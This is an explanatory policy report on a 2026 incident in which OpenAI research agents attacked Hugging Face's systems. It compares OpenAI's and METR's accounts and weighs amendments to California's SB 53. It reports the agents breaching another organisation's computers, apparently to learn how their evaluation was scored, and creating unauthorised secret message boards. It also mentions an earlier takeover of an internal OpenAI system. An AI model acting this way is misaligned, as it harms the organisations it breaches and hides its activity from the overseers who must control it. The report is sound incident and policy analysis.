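OpenAI and METR disagree most clearly about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement, on July 21, that the agents wanted to obtain the test's solutions, and its August report still describes them as looking for answers to steal. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked. According to METR, the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers but wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had done so.

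The agents' motive affects what other developers should do. If agents attack a company to steal answers, a developer can reduce the temptation by keeping the answers off the internet. That won't help much if the agents want to know how the developer will judge them. METR's explanation seems better supported because the team traced it through the agents' messages, but the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for those records.

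The accounts also give different impressions of how unusual the behaviour was. OpenAI calls the breach an "outlier scenario" produced by a rare combination of events. But OpenAI researchers told METR's team that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. Both can be true, since agents might often communicate in secret but rarely attack anyone. A regulator would still want to know about the secret communication as well as the attack.

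OpenAI's account became clearer over time. In its July statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity internally". That is true of the July 19 alert, but the attack on Hugging Face was over by then, and a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught it. OpenAI also described the stronger model as "pre-release". A week later, it added a dated note explaining that the model was a research prototype never intended for public release.

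Agreement between the two August reports is weaker evidence than it may seem, because METR's data came from OpenAI and OpenAI drew on METR's findings, although METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publishing its own. METR also didn't check OpenAI's other claims, including that the models became more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when OpenAI tested them with the software and instructions it uses for ChatGPT. That would be very reassuring if true, so it would be a good claim for an outside tester to check first.

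### The argument over amending SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major AI developer to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for behaviour that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also wants stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

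This would address the slowest part of the July case, because better monitoring might have revealed the attack while it was happening. But in its published wording, OpenAI asks for monitoring and doesn't mention a duty to report the findings. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect an identical breach within an hour and still not have to tell the state.

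The law's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, blames its narrowness. Governor Newsom vetoed Wiener's broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 the following year. Wiener now says that was a mistake, according to Pho. When Newsom signed SB 53, Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened it.

Only months earlier, in February, Wiener had recommended the narrower law, SB 53, as a national standard and described it as focused on transparency but still favourable to innovation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). The two positions are compatible, since a legislator can defend the best bill he could pass and still wish it had been stronger. The breach also does not refute the main argument for narrow triggers, which is that vague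 ones would swamp officials with trivial reports.

OpenAI told the victim, the Commission and the public within about two days without any order from California, which defenders of the law could also cite. But its disclosure is weaker evidence of what a company would do if the victim had noticed nothing, because OpenAI had little chance of keeping its role secret for long. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found an OpenAI network name in their own records.

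Arnold and Llerena suggest a good way to limit the burden of reporting, with wide triggers for short, simple reports and narrow triggers for demanding disclosures. California's short form would suit the wide triggers. Arnold and Llerena would also let an agency adjust the triggers by regulation, since an event that is surprising now may be routine in two years. For a breach like this one, they would accept a later deadline for the full account so that engineers can deal with the emergency first.

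The smallest useful change would be to remove the injury requirement from the loss-of-control clause and specify that an agent's unauthorised access to another organisation's computers counts. That would cover the July breach without anyone having to decide whether the agents were deceptive or how much they had raised the risk of catastrophe. It wouldn't cover the takeover of OpenAI's own system on July 5, so legislators who want earlier warnings would also have to require reports of serious breaches of a developer's internal controls.

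California has not yet amended the law. Its legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's request, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The wider reporting duties that Newsom's experts proposed in November are still recommendations. Wiener has joined Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, who wrote the New York and Illinois laws, in asking AI companies to negotiate a safety pact with independent verification. They expect AI to advance faster than governments can act, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026), but they say the pact shouldn't replace legislation.
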